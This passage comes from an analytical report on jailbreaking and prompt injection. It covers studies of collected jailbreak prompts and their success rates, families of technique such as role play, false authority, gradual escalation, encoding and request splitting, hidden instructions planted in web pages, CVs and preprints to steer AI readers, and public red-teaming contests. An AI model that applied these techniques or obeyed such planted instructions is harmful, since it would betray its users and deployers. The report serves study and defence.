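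*RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) turns conversations posted by users of a Korean forum into a safety test for language models. In these conversations, the users had, for fun, tested a social chatbot, tried to "tame" it or pursued sexual exchanges with it. The researchers made them into 609 prompts that test whether a model can recognise what such a user is trying to do.

People also use prompt injection against social media accounts they suspect of being bots. An account that drops its argument to obey a stranger's irrelevant order is probably run by a language model. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) presents this as a form of peaceful resistance to automated propaganda. Its example is a widely shared screenshot of an account with a Russian flag that had been spreading false claims about the war in Ukraine. The paper rightly labels the screenshot unverified, since a human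 could have played along or faked the exchange. Even a genuine exposure would discredit whoever runs the account but provide little evidence about the company that trained the model.

### Academics who collect attacks

University researchers turn attacks into datasets that other people use to test models. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had made or reused such datasets. Fifteen were PhD students, and one was still in high school. Several had become interested after watching ordinary users get around safeguards. One had seen Reddit users post detailed answers about robbery they had got from ChatGPT. Others came to the subject through a competition, the requirements of the EU's AI Act or an existing technical interest.

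Professional incentives shape what these researchers study. One with a machine learning background disliked work that consisted of rewriting prompts because he thought it contributed little technically. Twenty of the 22 treated red teaming as a search through the enormous space of possible prompts, and they judged a method by its attack success rate and by how much of that space it covered. Nineteen studied single prompts and replies, so most of these datasets would miss a user who gets a chatbot to comply by persisting for an hour.

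Academic work is also not always independent of the industry. Before choosing whom to invite, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues identified 107 suitable datasets and code collections. Universities alone produced 39, collaborations between universities and companies 34, companies alone 19, and open-source communities 15. Companies were therefore involved in about half. This doesn't make the datasets unreliable, and a company partner may have nothing to do with the model being tested.

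The researchers found it much harder to reach people inside companies. Only three of the 16 they invited accepted, which fits their observation that company red teaming is often confidential. A study of red teaming in China included more company staff.

### Paid testers

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, including company employees, contractors from outside firms and university researchers. More than half had under a year's experience. Their accounts support the suspicion that an employer can limit what a tester finds.

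Eleven participants described testing that began only after the software was complete, when a serious finding meant expensive changes and a late launch. A contractor recalled that on the fifth day of one exercise, his boss hinted that the testers should let the defending team win to avoid trouble later. Another contractor's team got into a weather prediction system through a back door, paused the sensors that fed it and produced fake disaster reports. Managers at first thought the reports might make good promotional material, but they later became furious and ordered the team to stop, although the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

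Other testers had little freedom to begin with. One wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of the four to five thousand sensitive terms on a list compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms. An engineer at an online retailer admitted that her company aimed only to be the second-least compliant in the industry, so that regulators would go after someone else, and did not aim to be safe. A university researcher said that insiders are less inventive because they tend to look for the faults they expect from knowing how their colleagues trained the model. By contrast, two of the academics reported their findings directly to regulators.

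These recollections come from 17 people in one country with its own rules on online content, so they show how managers interfere but not how often. An uninvited attacker has no boss to give such hints, which is the best reason to value independence even when the outsider is less skilled.

### Strain from the work

Paid testers may spend whole days drawing violent or sexual material out of a model and labelling it. Most of the companies Ren and colleagues heard about offered no formal psychological support. One tester said staff had to look after their own mental health, and another felt guilty about adding to colleagues' distress. At one company, managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women after men complained of its effects on their lives and some left. The managers considered women more "stable" and less likely to quit.

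*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares red teamers with content moderators, who can develop lasting symptoms from repeated exposure to disturbing material, but notes that there is little empirical research on red teamers. Unlike moderators, who judge what other people have made, red teamers have to imagine what a malicious person would want and then ask for it. For this reason, *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that testers' unmet mental health needs are a workplace safety issue. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Microsoft's red team also accepts that its members may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing output and need support. Suggested remedies include warnings, breaks and the right to refuse a topic.

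Hobbyists can encounter the same material, but they choose their subjects and can stop when they like. That freedom protects them, and it also means nobody makes them test the unpleasant subjects a thorough check must cover.

### The groups compared

None of these studies was designed to interview rival companies, state institutes or criminals. A rival's motives can be hard to judge. For example, according to Mike Masnick of Techdirt, Amazon told the US government about the jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors and also develops its own models. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic shut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

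State bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute also attack models, often before release and with the developer's cooperation. Evidence about criminals comes mainly from people who monitor their channels, such as the group that found jailbreaks for sale on Telegram. The last three rows of the table are therefore based on reports of what these groups do, and the groups' motives are partly inferred.

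| Group | Main motive | Independence from the developer | Does it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | Fun, curiosity and standing; for some, concern about developers' claims | High, though some take paid work | Often, but studies mostly reach those who do |
| Users annoyed by filters | Getting something the product refuses | High, though they rely on the product | Some complain on forums; the share is unknown |
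| Academics | Technical interest, publications, making models safer | Mixed; companies had a hand in about half of the datasets that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues identified | Usually |
| Security firms | Fees and reputation | Mixed; a client can stop a test | Their own research, often; work for clients, seldom |
| Paid testers | Wages, sometimes a sense of duty | Low; the employer sets the targets | Only what the employer allows |
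| Rival companies | Commercial advantage, possibly real concern | Free of the developer's control, but with a stake in the result | Sometimes; they may go to a government instead |
| State institutes | Public safety and national security | Separate from the developer, but often reliant on it for early access | Selected results |
| Criminals | Money, or help with a crime | Complete | No; they sell methods or share them privately |

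## Collected prompts and the kinds of technique in use

Besides interviewing attackers, researchers have collected their prompts from forums, chat servers and web pages. This lets them trace how a jailbreak spreads without relying on what attackers are willing to say.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023. They took them from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. They counted 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way. Three people then independently labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly. The paper takes its title from the best-known family of these prompts, which told ChatGPT to play a character with no rules.

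Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts refined jailbreaks for more than 100 days and posted nine each on average. The most prolific, a Discord user, shared 36 over 250 days and soon adapted them from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and to Bard, the predecessor of Gemini.

Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts into 131 clusters by similarity of wording. About nine in ten clusters held fewer than nine prompts, and these small clusters typically appeared in two sources, involved two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger ones averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. The researchers plausibly suggest that people pass on what works, but their own tests give this little support. On GPT-3.5, prompts from the large clusters succeeded 68.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for a sample from the small ones. How widely a prompt spreads may depend as much on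 luck and a prominent first post as on its quality.

Jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. One cluster took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users had asked one another not to post it publicly, where a company might notice. A collector can therefore first see a method months after its first use, and a method that stays inside a closed group never enters the collection.

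### Failed attempts and people who never post

Chat logs also record failed jailbreaks, which people seldom post. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined 2.2 million logged conversations from six public datasets, two of them from hacker contests. It counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if automatic scoring rated both the user's text and the model's reply as toxic, and as a failed one if only the user's text was toxic. By this measure, 36,288 attempts succeeded and 73,941 failed, a failure rate of about two thirds.

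That fraction is less reliable than the size of the dataset suggests because the labels ignore intent. A user who swears at the chatbot counts as an attacker, but politely coaxing out instructions for a poison counts as ordinary conversation.

Creo and colleagues used the same labels to ask whether jailbreaking takes unusual skill. The supposed jailbreak attempts barely differed from normal conversations on measures such as length, variety of vocabulary and predictability. In the only dataset that covered enough time to show a trend, users stayed about as toxic throughout, but the replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. The researchers conclude that jailbreaks written by people have a ceiling of complexity and that developers do not face an endless arms race. The drop in toxic replies is good evidence of improvement in one service, but the ceiling is much less certain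 because an elaborate, polite jailbreak would have been counted as a normal conversation. The deliberate jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times as long as ordinary shared prompts, although longer ones did not work significantly better.

Collections of posts also miss nearly everyone who tries a jailbreak without posting about it. The British survey by Grosse and Ebert alone reached 228 people who had tried, while a year of posts from 14 popular sources yielded 803 accounts. Anonymous prompts don't show the writer's sex or purpose. In the survey, women made up 26% of the people who had tried a jailbreak and 42% of chatbot users.

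### Success rates from 2023

To find out whether the shared prompts worked, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 uses that OpenAI prohibited, such as fraud, malware and political lobbying. They took five prompts from each of the 11 large clusters and tried every combination five times:

$$13 \times 30 \times 5 \times 11 \times 5 = 107{,}250$$

The test therefore had 390 distinct questions, and the total is larger because they were asked with different prompts and repeated. The researchers ran it on six models. On GPT-3.5, the average jailbreak success rate was 68.5%, but the model answered 41.0% of the questions without a jailbreak. On lobbying, jailbreaks lowered the rate from 96.7% to 89.6%. The results for illegal activity are more informative because the model refused most of those questions when asked directly. It answered 5.3% of them without a jailbreak and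 51.7% with one.

Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days. It may not have worked for all of that time. The main test used a fixed version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023, and when the researchers repeated it on later versions the results changed abruptly:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Asked directly | Average, large clusters | Most effective prompt |
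|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

By November, adding a well-known jailbreak to a forbidden question made an answer less likely. The new version even refused to add one and one when the request included an old jailbreak, so the researchers inferred that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard that detected the wording of jailbreaks. It answered the forbidden questions as often as before when they were asked without a jailbreak. Rewording the jailbreaks restored much of their effect, and three from the smaller clusters still worked more than 80% of the time unchanged.

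The developers' responses bear on the premise that a developer must fix a fault or restate its claim. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of five of the six models. When they submitted the paper, only LMSYS, which had made one of the open models, had acknowledged the report. Yet OpenAI had evidently made a change. Outsiders could detect it by comparing the current version with dated older ones that the company still offered, but they could not tell whether the public posts had prompted it.

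*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) is a smaller study from earlier that year. The researchers took 78 prompts from JailbreakChat, a website whose users voted on how well each prompt worked, and combined them with 40 forbidden questions. They ran each combination five times on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for a total of 31,200 queries, and judged the results by hand. They reported an overall success rate of 86.3%, with GPT-4 resisting better than GPT-3.5. A high rate was likely because the prompts came from a site devoted to jailbreaks that worked. The two studies are also not fully independent, since Shen and colleagues took 79 prompts from the same site.

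None of these rates describes a current product. In FAR.AI's 2026 test, public techniques yielded no universal jailbreaks against two of the four models but hundreds against the other two. Publicly known methods no longer work reliably against the best-defended services, but they still work on some widely used ones.

### Families of technique

Liu and colleagues sorted their 78 prompts into ten patterns under three headings, and one prompt could fall under several. Users set up a pretence in 76 prompts, claimed special privileges for themselves or the model in 14, and turned the request into a different task, such as translation, in five. Other researchers group techniques differently. *SoK* (2026), a later classification of prompt injections, divides the techniques that change the task among four families, and the interview study by Inie and colleagues listed 12 strategies and 35 techniques.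 Grouping techniques by the weakness they exploit gives a shorter list.

Role play and fiction rely on a model's tendency to continue a text in whatever character the text has established, so the forbidden answer becomes something the character would say. False claims of authority or purpose work because a model cannot check who is typing. A user can pose as a developer with special access or a researcher with a good reason for asking.

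In gradual escalation, the user begins with something harmless and moves on in small steps. Each message looks like a reasonable continuation, even if the model would have refused the last one had it come first. Other users disguise the wording of a request. Developers train safeguards largely on plain requests, so the safeguards may miss the same request in a rarer language or in the form of a computer program. Users also split a request into pieces to get it past a filter that judges one piece at a time, since each piece can look innocent even when the whole would not.

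Instructions hidden in documents exploit the problem described at the start, that a model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one string of text.

Collections of single prompts distort how often people use each family of technique. Pretence and false authority fit into one message that anyone can copy, so they dominate these collections. Escalation happens over a whole conversation and mostly goes unrecorded. Many prompts also mix families. Prompts in one of the largest clusters Shen and colleagues found claimed a special mode, ordered the model to disregard earlier instructions, and made false statements about what it could know.

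The original do-anything character stopped spreading on the sources in the study after October 2023, but in 2026 the security company Palo Alto Networks reported finding the same character and the same claims of a special mode in instructions planted in live web pages. People evidently keep copying these old formulas without checking whether they still work.

### Hidden instructions on web pages

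Indirect prompt injection was mainly a laboratory demonstration for some time. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) measured how common it has become by searching about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. More than half of the 27,860 matches were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, out of 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts.

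This is about eight pages in a million, which is a minimum because the search would miss instructions in other languages or unfamiliar wording.

Site operators had planted about 81% of the injections themselves. To study purposes, the researchers added cases from two targeted searches, for a total of 15,387, and allowed each to have more than one aim. The most common aim, found in 8,894 cases, was to disrupt the program reading the page, usually by making it produce nonsense. Another 4,093 tried to stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, 3,096 tried to expose a visitor as a bot, 1,521 promoted a product, source or person, and 13 tried to steal data. Most of this looks like a dispute between website owners and the companies that scrape their pages, and few of the injections threaten the person using the AI.

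About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. 54 templates accounted for 95% of all cases.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 injections on 13 models by asking each model to summarise the pages containing them, in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small open models did so in 4.2% of runs, and in 8% when they received the page as plain text. Closed commercial models did so in five of 800 runs, or 0.6%. Some of the apparent resistance occurred because long pages exceeded what some models could process, so they returned no usable summary. In six runs, the output identified the injection as an attack, but the model still followed it.

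These low rates come from crude, mostly recycled instructions and a task in which the model could only write a summary, so they don't indicate what a skilled attacker could do to an agent with access to its owner's email or money. The people who plant such text don't normally check whether it works or report the result, so it became a test of the models only when researchers collected it and ran it.

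Google also scanned Common Crawl, with similar results. It found pranks, attempts to win favourable mentions from AI search tools, requests to add context to summaries and efforts to keep AI agents out. The attempts at theft or destruction seemed to be mostly experiments by individual site owners. But detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, so the rise could be a few pages or many. Its agreement with the academic study is limited confirmation, since both searched the same archive for familiar phrases and both missed most social media.

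Security companies describe the threat in stronger terms. Palo Alto Networks says criminals are "actively" using indirect injection, and it found pages that tried to trigger unauthorised payments or delete data. One page, an advertisement for fake military glasses, contained 24 separate attempts to make an automated ad checker approve it. The company knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an ad checker in real use. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against these attacks, and its severity ratings are based on what the attacker hoped to achieve. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two more campaigns, which another security company, Zscaler, discovered. One was a payment scam disguised as software documentation, which the attackers pushed up the search rankings so that agents would find it. Some criminals are almost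 certainly attempting these attacks, but the number of victims is unknown.

### Job applications

Some job applicants have hidden text in their CVs telling an automated screener to rate them highly. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 prompts promoting a job candidate, on 40 pages at 23 hosts. This count is a poor measure of the practice because most people send their CVs straight to employers, where no public archive records them. Some employers also hide instructions in application forms to detect AI agents filling them in. Palo Alto Networks rates recruitment manipulation as medium severity because it can corrupt a hiring decision, but classes the known cases as low-impact.

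### Preprints aimed at AI reviewers

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers were hiding instructions in manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv to influence any chatbot a reviewer might use. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers, one more than the newspaper had found. Ten contained only an instruction to give a favourable review, three an instruction to recommend acceptance, two contained both, and three had a detailed outline of the praise to give. Seven used identical wording, which suggests that authors had copied from one another. The same searches of four other preprint servers found nothing. The 18 papers are a lower bound, because authors could also have hidden instructions in the version they submitted and removed them before posting it.

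One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the hidden text as a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI where the rules forbid it, a version of the argument that an uninvited attack can serve as a public check. Lin answers that a real trap would use neutral or absurd text, which would expose the reviewer without helping the author. All of the hidden instructions favoured the author, and he classes them as a questionable research practice. He proposes that journals use the technique themselves, planting harmless markers to detect reviewers who use AI without permission.

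The hidden instructions probably had little effect. Lin found that they made no difference when the user had explicitly asked the chatbot for criticism. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested an instruction from one of the preprints and found no clear benefit, because the model gave the paper a very high rating even without it. The model also ignored the order to leave out the weaknesses. Purpose-built injections have had much larger effects in experiments, and Lin cites one in which the average score rose from 5.34 to 7.99.

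*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of later work, reports that some AI reviewers remain highly vulnerable to such instructions, while others resist them considerably better. It also describes a study in which rewriting papers, without adding hidden text or changing their scientific content, raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points.

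## Public contests in which many people attack a model

Public contests can show how often an attack works, unlike collections of shared prompts, which leave out most of the failures. A contest runs on the organiser's own platform, which logs every attempt. The organiser picks a model and normally keeps it unchanged until the end, states exactly what counts as a win, and appoints a judge, usually a program, to decide who has won. Prizes attract participants. NIST, the US standards agency, describes such competitions as "a unique way" to assess how secure AI systems are under attack.

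The unchanged target also makes a failed retest easier to interpret, since the organiser has normally not altered the model in between.

### HackAPrompt

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes an early contest that drew more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries. Each of its ten challenges consisted of a deployer's instructions with a gap for the contestant's text. In one, the instructions made the model a translation bot. The contestant had to make the model print a fixed phrase or reveal a key hidden in the instructions. The organisers chose these goals so that a program could recognise success and nobody would produce anything dangerous. The contest therefore tested prompt injection and system prompt extraction, and its results provide little evidence about whether a model will refuse to help with a crime.

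Contestants could attack GPT-3, ChatGPT or the open model FLAN-T5. They experimented in an online playground, then submitted files of ten prompts, one per challenge, to compete for a place on the leaderboard. The organisers reran each entry before scoring it, using settings that made the model's replies as repeatable as possible.

In the playground, 43,295 of 560,161 prompts (7.7%) worked. Among the prompts entered for scoring, 34,641 of 41,596 (83.2%) worked. People entered prompts they already knew to be good, so the higher rate resembles what a visitor to a jailbreaking forum would see, and the lower rate is closer to what the attackers experienced. Contestants solved nine of the ten challenges within days, although the organisers had followed the best practice of the time and thought the challenges were robust. Nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis and may have no solution.

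### The DEF CON events

The August 2023 event at the DEF CON hacker conference, one of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, was broader and much shorter. The organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire), reports that 2,244 people tested models built by Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for the White House science office, describes the event as the first public assessment of its kind.

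Each contestant had 50 minutes and a list of 21 tasks, and the winners received a graphics card, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) compares the format to the quiz show Jeopardy. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports that the subjects included political misinformation, demographic bias, security breaches and chatbots that claimed to be sentient.

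The headline total of 165,000 is a count of messages, about 74 per person. One attempt at a task could take a whole conversation, so dividing successes by messages would not give an attack success rate. The 50-minute time limit was enough to show what a newcomer can get from a chatbot, but skilled attackers in other contests often needed many hours.

The following year's event at DEF CON came closer to testing a developer's claims. Its organisers gave everyone the same model and its model card, the document in which a developer describes what the model is meant to do. Contestants had to find flaws that the card did not capture, as a winner explains in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) adds that contestants all used Inspect, an open-source testing framework from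 Britain's AI Security Institute, and that the exercise focused on how to report flaws rather than on one-off prompts. A developer can answer a well-documented mismatch between a model and its card only by changing one of them or disputing the finding.

### Gray Swan's agent contests

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for their developers, has run contests on its Arena website since September 2024. The first contest targeted chatbots. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), chief executive Matt Fredrikson recalled that attackers often broke openly released Chinese models within minutes but needed many hours to break models from OpenAI and Anthropic. He said clever attackers could usually break those models within about a day.

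*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in attacking AI agents that Gray Swan and the AI Security Institute held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated settings. A contestant might try to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records, or make a shopping assistant buy a gun for a user it knew to be 14. Contestants could type to the agent directly or plant instructions in material it would read. They did not know which model they were attacking. An automated judge ruled on each submission, and contestants could appeal its rulings to human experts at the institute. Prizes totaling $171,800 were awarded for the number of successes, speed and being first.

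Contestants succeeded more than 62,000 times, and every model failed at least once on every goal. On average, indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. A single attack per goal caused violations on 20% to 60% of the goals, depending on the model. With ten attacks per goal, the figure approached 100% for most models.

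A second contest, held late that year, covered only indirect injection. Attackers had to make the agent do something harmful and, as a new condition, make its final message to the user look innocent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

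Although Claude's figure was only 0.5%, contestants still beat it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. For all the models, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. The researchers also replayed 2,679 successful attacks. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while those that had beaten a weaker model, Qwen3 VL, never worked on Opus. Some attacks failed when replayed on the model they had originally beaten, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

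### The largest contests of 2026

King Arthur had the most participants of the 2026 contests found. It was run by Stormrae, a company that recruits the public to test AI. Contestants tried to persuade an AI agent to pay out money from its own cryptocurrency wallet. In its announcement, *Stormrae Hosts Record Breaking Solana-Based AI Challenge With 15,000 Participants* (ACCESS Newswire, 2026), Stormrae claims 14,959 participants, 64,526 prompts and five successes, which earned more than $28,000. Nobody appears to have checked these numbers independently.

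Five of the 64,526 prompts succeeded, or about one in 13,000, but this low rate isn't comparable with those of the other contests. Contestants bought credits to take part and sent only about four prompts each, while HackAPrompt's contestants averaged about 200 in the playground and those in the first agent contest about 900. The announcement doesn't name the model, so the result can't be used to support or refute any developer's claim.

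Indirect Prompt Injection Black, which Gray Swan opened on 20 October 2026, is the largest of these contests by prize money. Kahn reports a fund of $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. A human contestant must direct any agent being tested, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the targets as "production agent harnesses", meaning the software that companies actually put around their models. One premise of the argument for adversarial users is that they have access to the product as customers get it. This contest would meet that premise better than earlier ones that used purpose-built simulations.

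### Anthropic's challenge

Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 is the clearest case of a contest testing a developer's claim. It tested Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of filters around Claude meant to stop universal jailbreaks that would give non-experts detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a model generate many examples of each, and used them to train one classifier to screen prompts and another to screen replies as they appeared.

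*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's earlier trial of a prototype with invited testers. Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 people who applied through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and about 183 took an active part over two months. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. A program compared each answer with what an unrestricted model would have written, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high for detail.

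None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. When answers had to match the unrestricted model's full level of detail, the best tester passed on six questions, even with all their reports combined. One report had seemed to succeed, but an investigation found that a programming error had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the reply. Anthropic put the total effort at more than 3,000 hours, the low end of an estimate centred on 4,720 hours.

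Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the prototype would have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Anthropic therefore built a more practical version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that in automated tests with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a version from 3 to 10 February, in eight levels that each posed a question about chemical weapons.

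The results of the invited and public tests were:

| | Invited testers | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Active participants | About 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (range 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| People who passed on every question | None | Four |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

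For five days nobody passed all eight levels. On 9 February, Anthropic's Jan Leike announced that one participant had done so but that nobody had found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). Four days later, Anthropic reported in its final account that four people or teams had passed every level and that one team had found a universal jailbreak. Another participant's method was close to universal, but it involved feeding the model parts of one answer and making substantial changes for other questions. The other two used different tricks on different questions.

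The public did not necessarily do better because it was more talented. The two groups faced different classifiers and questions, and the public received instant feedback from an automatic grader. But the earlier result was also weaker evidence than it looked. Suppose attackers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that they find none in $t$ hours is

$$e^{-\lambda t}$$

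If testers succeed on average once per 3,700 hours, as in the public challenge, they have a 44% chance of finding nothing in 3,000 hours and a 28% chance of finding nothing in 4,720 hours. The invited testers could therefore easily have found nothing even if the system had the same weakness that the public later exposed. An early test that finds nothing is even less reassuring because real attackers adapt.

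The challenge disproved an impression that readers could take from the earlier result, that the public could not find a universal jailbreak for the new system. It did not contradict the result itself, which was that the invited testers had found none. Anthropic had also warned that the classifiers "may not prevent every universal jailbreak" and claimed only that finding one would take far more effort. The total of 3,700 hours is consistent with that claim, although nobody reported how many of those hours the winning team spent.

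On the third day of the contest, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak. It later also paid the other two winners. It found that its grader had refused to judge about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those on the fourth question. It regraded the work of two people who had fallen one level short. It kept the classifiers unchanged throughout the contest so that everyone attacked the same system, and afterwards promised to use the findings in later versions.

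By January 2026 the developer had a redesigned system that includes classifiers that judge a question and its answer together (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 reply filter had judged the reply separately, and some of the winners got past it with ciphers and other encodings. The redesign therefore addresses a weakness that the contest exposed, whether or not the contest prompted it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports over 1,700 hours of testing in which no attack got full answers to all eight questions. By the same arithmetic, a system no better than the one the public beat would go unbeaten for 1,700 hours about 63% of the time. The new result is encouraging, but the number of hours alone doesn't establish an improvement.

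The challenge worked better than most as a public check. Anthropic reported that its system had been beaten, and it named and paid the people who beat it. Outsiders still had to trust Anthropic's judgement of which successes were universal, and they couldn't repeat the winning attack because the company described the methods only by type and closed the demonstration.

### How prizes steer the attackers

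Contestants pursue whatever earns points. HackAPrompt scored each successful prompt by a formula:

$$s = k\,d\,(L-|p|)$$

Here $d$ is the difficulty of the challenge, from 1 to 10, $|p|$ is the prompt's length in tokens, $L$ is a large constant, and $k$ is 2 for ChatGPT and 1 for the other models. Schulhoff and colleagues had expected GPT-3 to attract the most attacks, because it was the default choice and had fewer defences than ChatGPT. It received 55,854 playground prompts, compared with 276,506 for ChatGPT, which earned double points, and 227,801 for FLAN-T5, which had its own $2,000 prize. The number of attacks on a model in such a contest therefore reflects the scoring and prizes more than which model people would most like to break.

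Prizes can also encourage people to exploit the grading instead of the model's weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the testers Anthropic invited had mainly done this. The most successful entries often relied on rewording a dangerous question until it was practically harmless, or on drawing out very long answers that gained marks for their length. They also noted that payment began once an answer had half the detail of the unrestricted model's, so testers had no financial reason to go further. A contest with eight questions about chemical weapons also attracts no entries about other failures, such as bad advice on suicide.

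### Who runs the contests and who enters

The companies whose models are under attack often pay for the contest, and their staff sometimes help write it up. The paper by Dziemian and colleagues has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes. One of the Anthropic authors is Javier Rando, whose criticism of academic jailbreak papers came up earlier. The organisers guarded against bias by giving each model a random name for each contestant, and the results were unflattering to several sponsors. But developers received the attacks on their own models, and the two institutes received all of the attacks, while the public received 95 that had worked on Qwen and on no closed model, so customers cannot use them to verify the published rate for Claude or GPT.

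Gray Swan has commercial interests. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that the company uses contest data to train two products, an automated attacker and a filter that companies can buy, and that its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. These contests therefore lack the independence that makes uninvited attackers valuable, though none of this suggests that anyone falsified a result. A sponsor that expects a humiliating result can also choose not to enter its model.

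The attackers are volunteers, and most earn little. The prize fund of each agent contest came to about $86 per participant. Kameron Bettridge, a security engineer at a games company, told Forbes that he had entered more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and made $10,000. He started because he found it funny to watch a model fail. A contest can miss the strongest attack, because someone whose technique is worth more to a criminal than the prize, or who wants to keep using it, has good reason not to enter.

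A few experts also make many of the discoveries in these contests. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Valen Tagliabue, the first person to pass all eight of Anthropic's levels, had been among the winners of HackAPrompt. In the indirect injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of near-identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios, four of which each came from a single person. If those four people had not taken part, the models would have looked safer. Fredrikson told Kahn that attacking agents now takes more technical skill and that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. A falling success rate in future contests might therefore reflect better models, weaker attackers or both.

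### Rates per attempt

The same contest can yield very different success rates, depending on what the organisers divide by:

| Contest | Successes divided by | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt | 560,161 playground prompts | 7.7% |
| HackAPrompt | 41,596 prompts entered for scoring | 83.2% |
| Agent contest, spring 2025 | About 1.8 million attempts | 3.4% |
| Agent contest, spring 2025 | User sessions, averaged | 12.7% |
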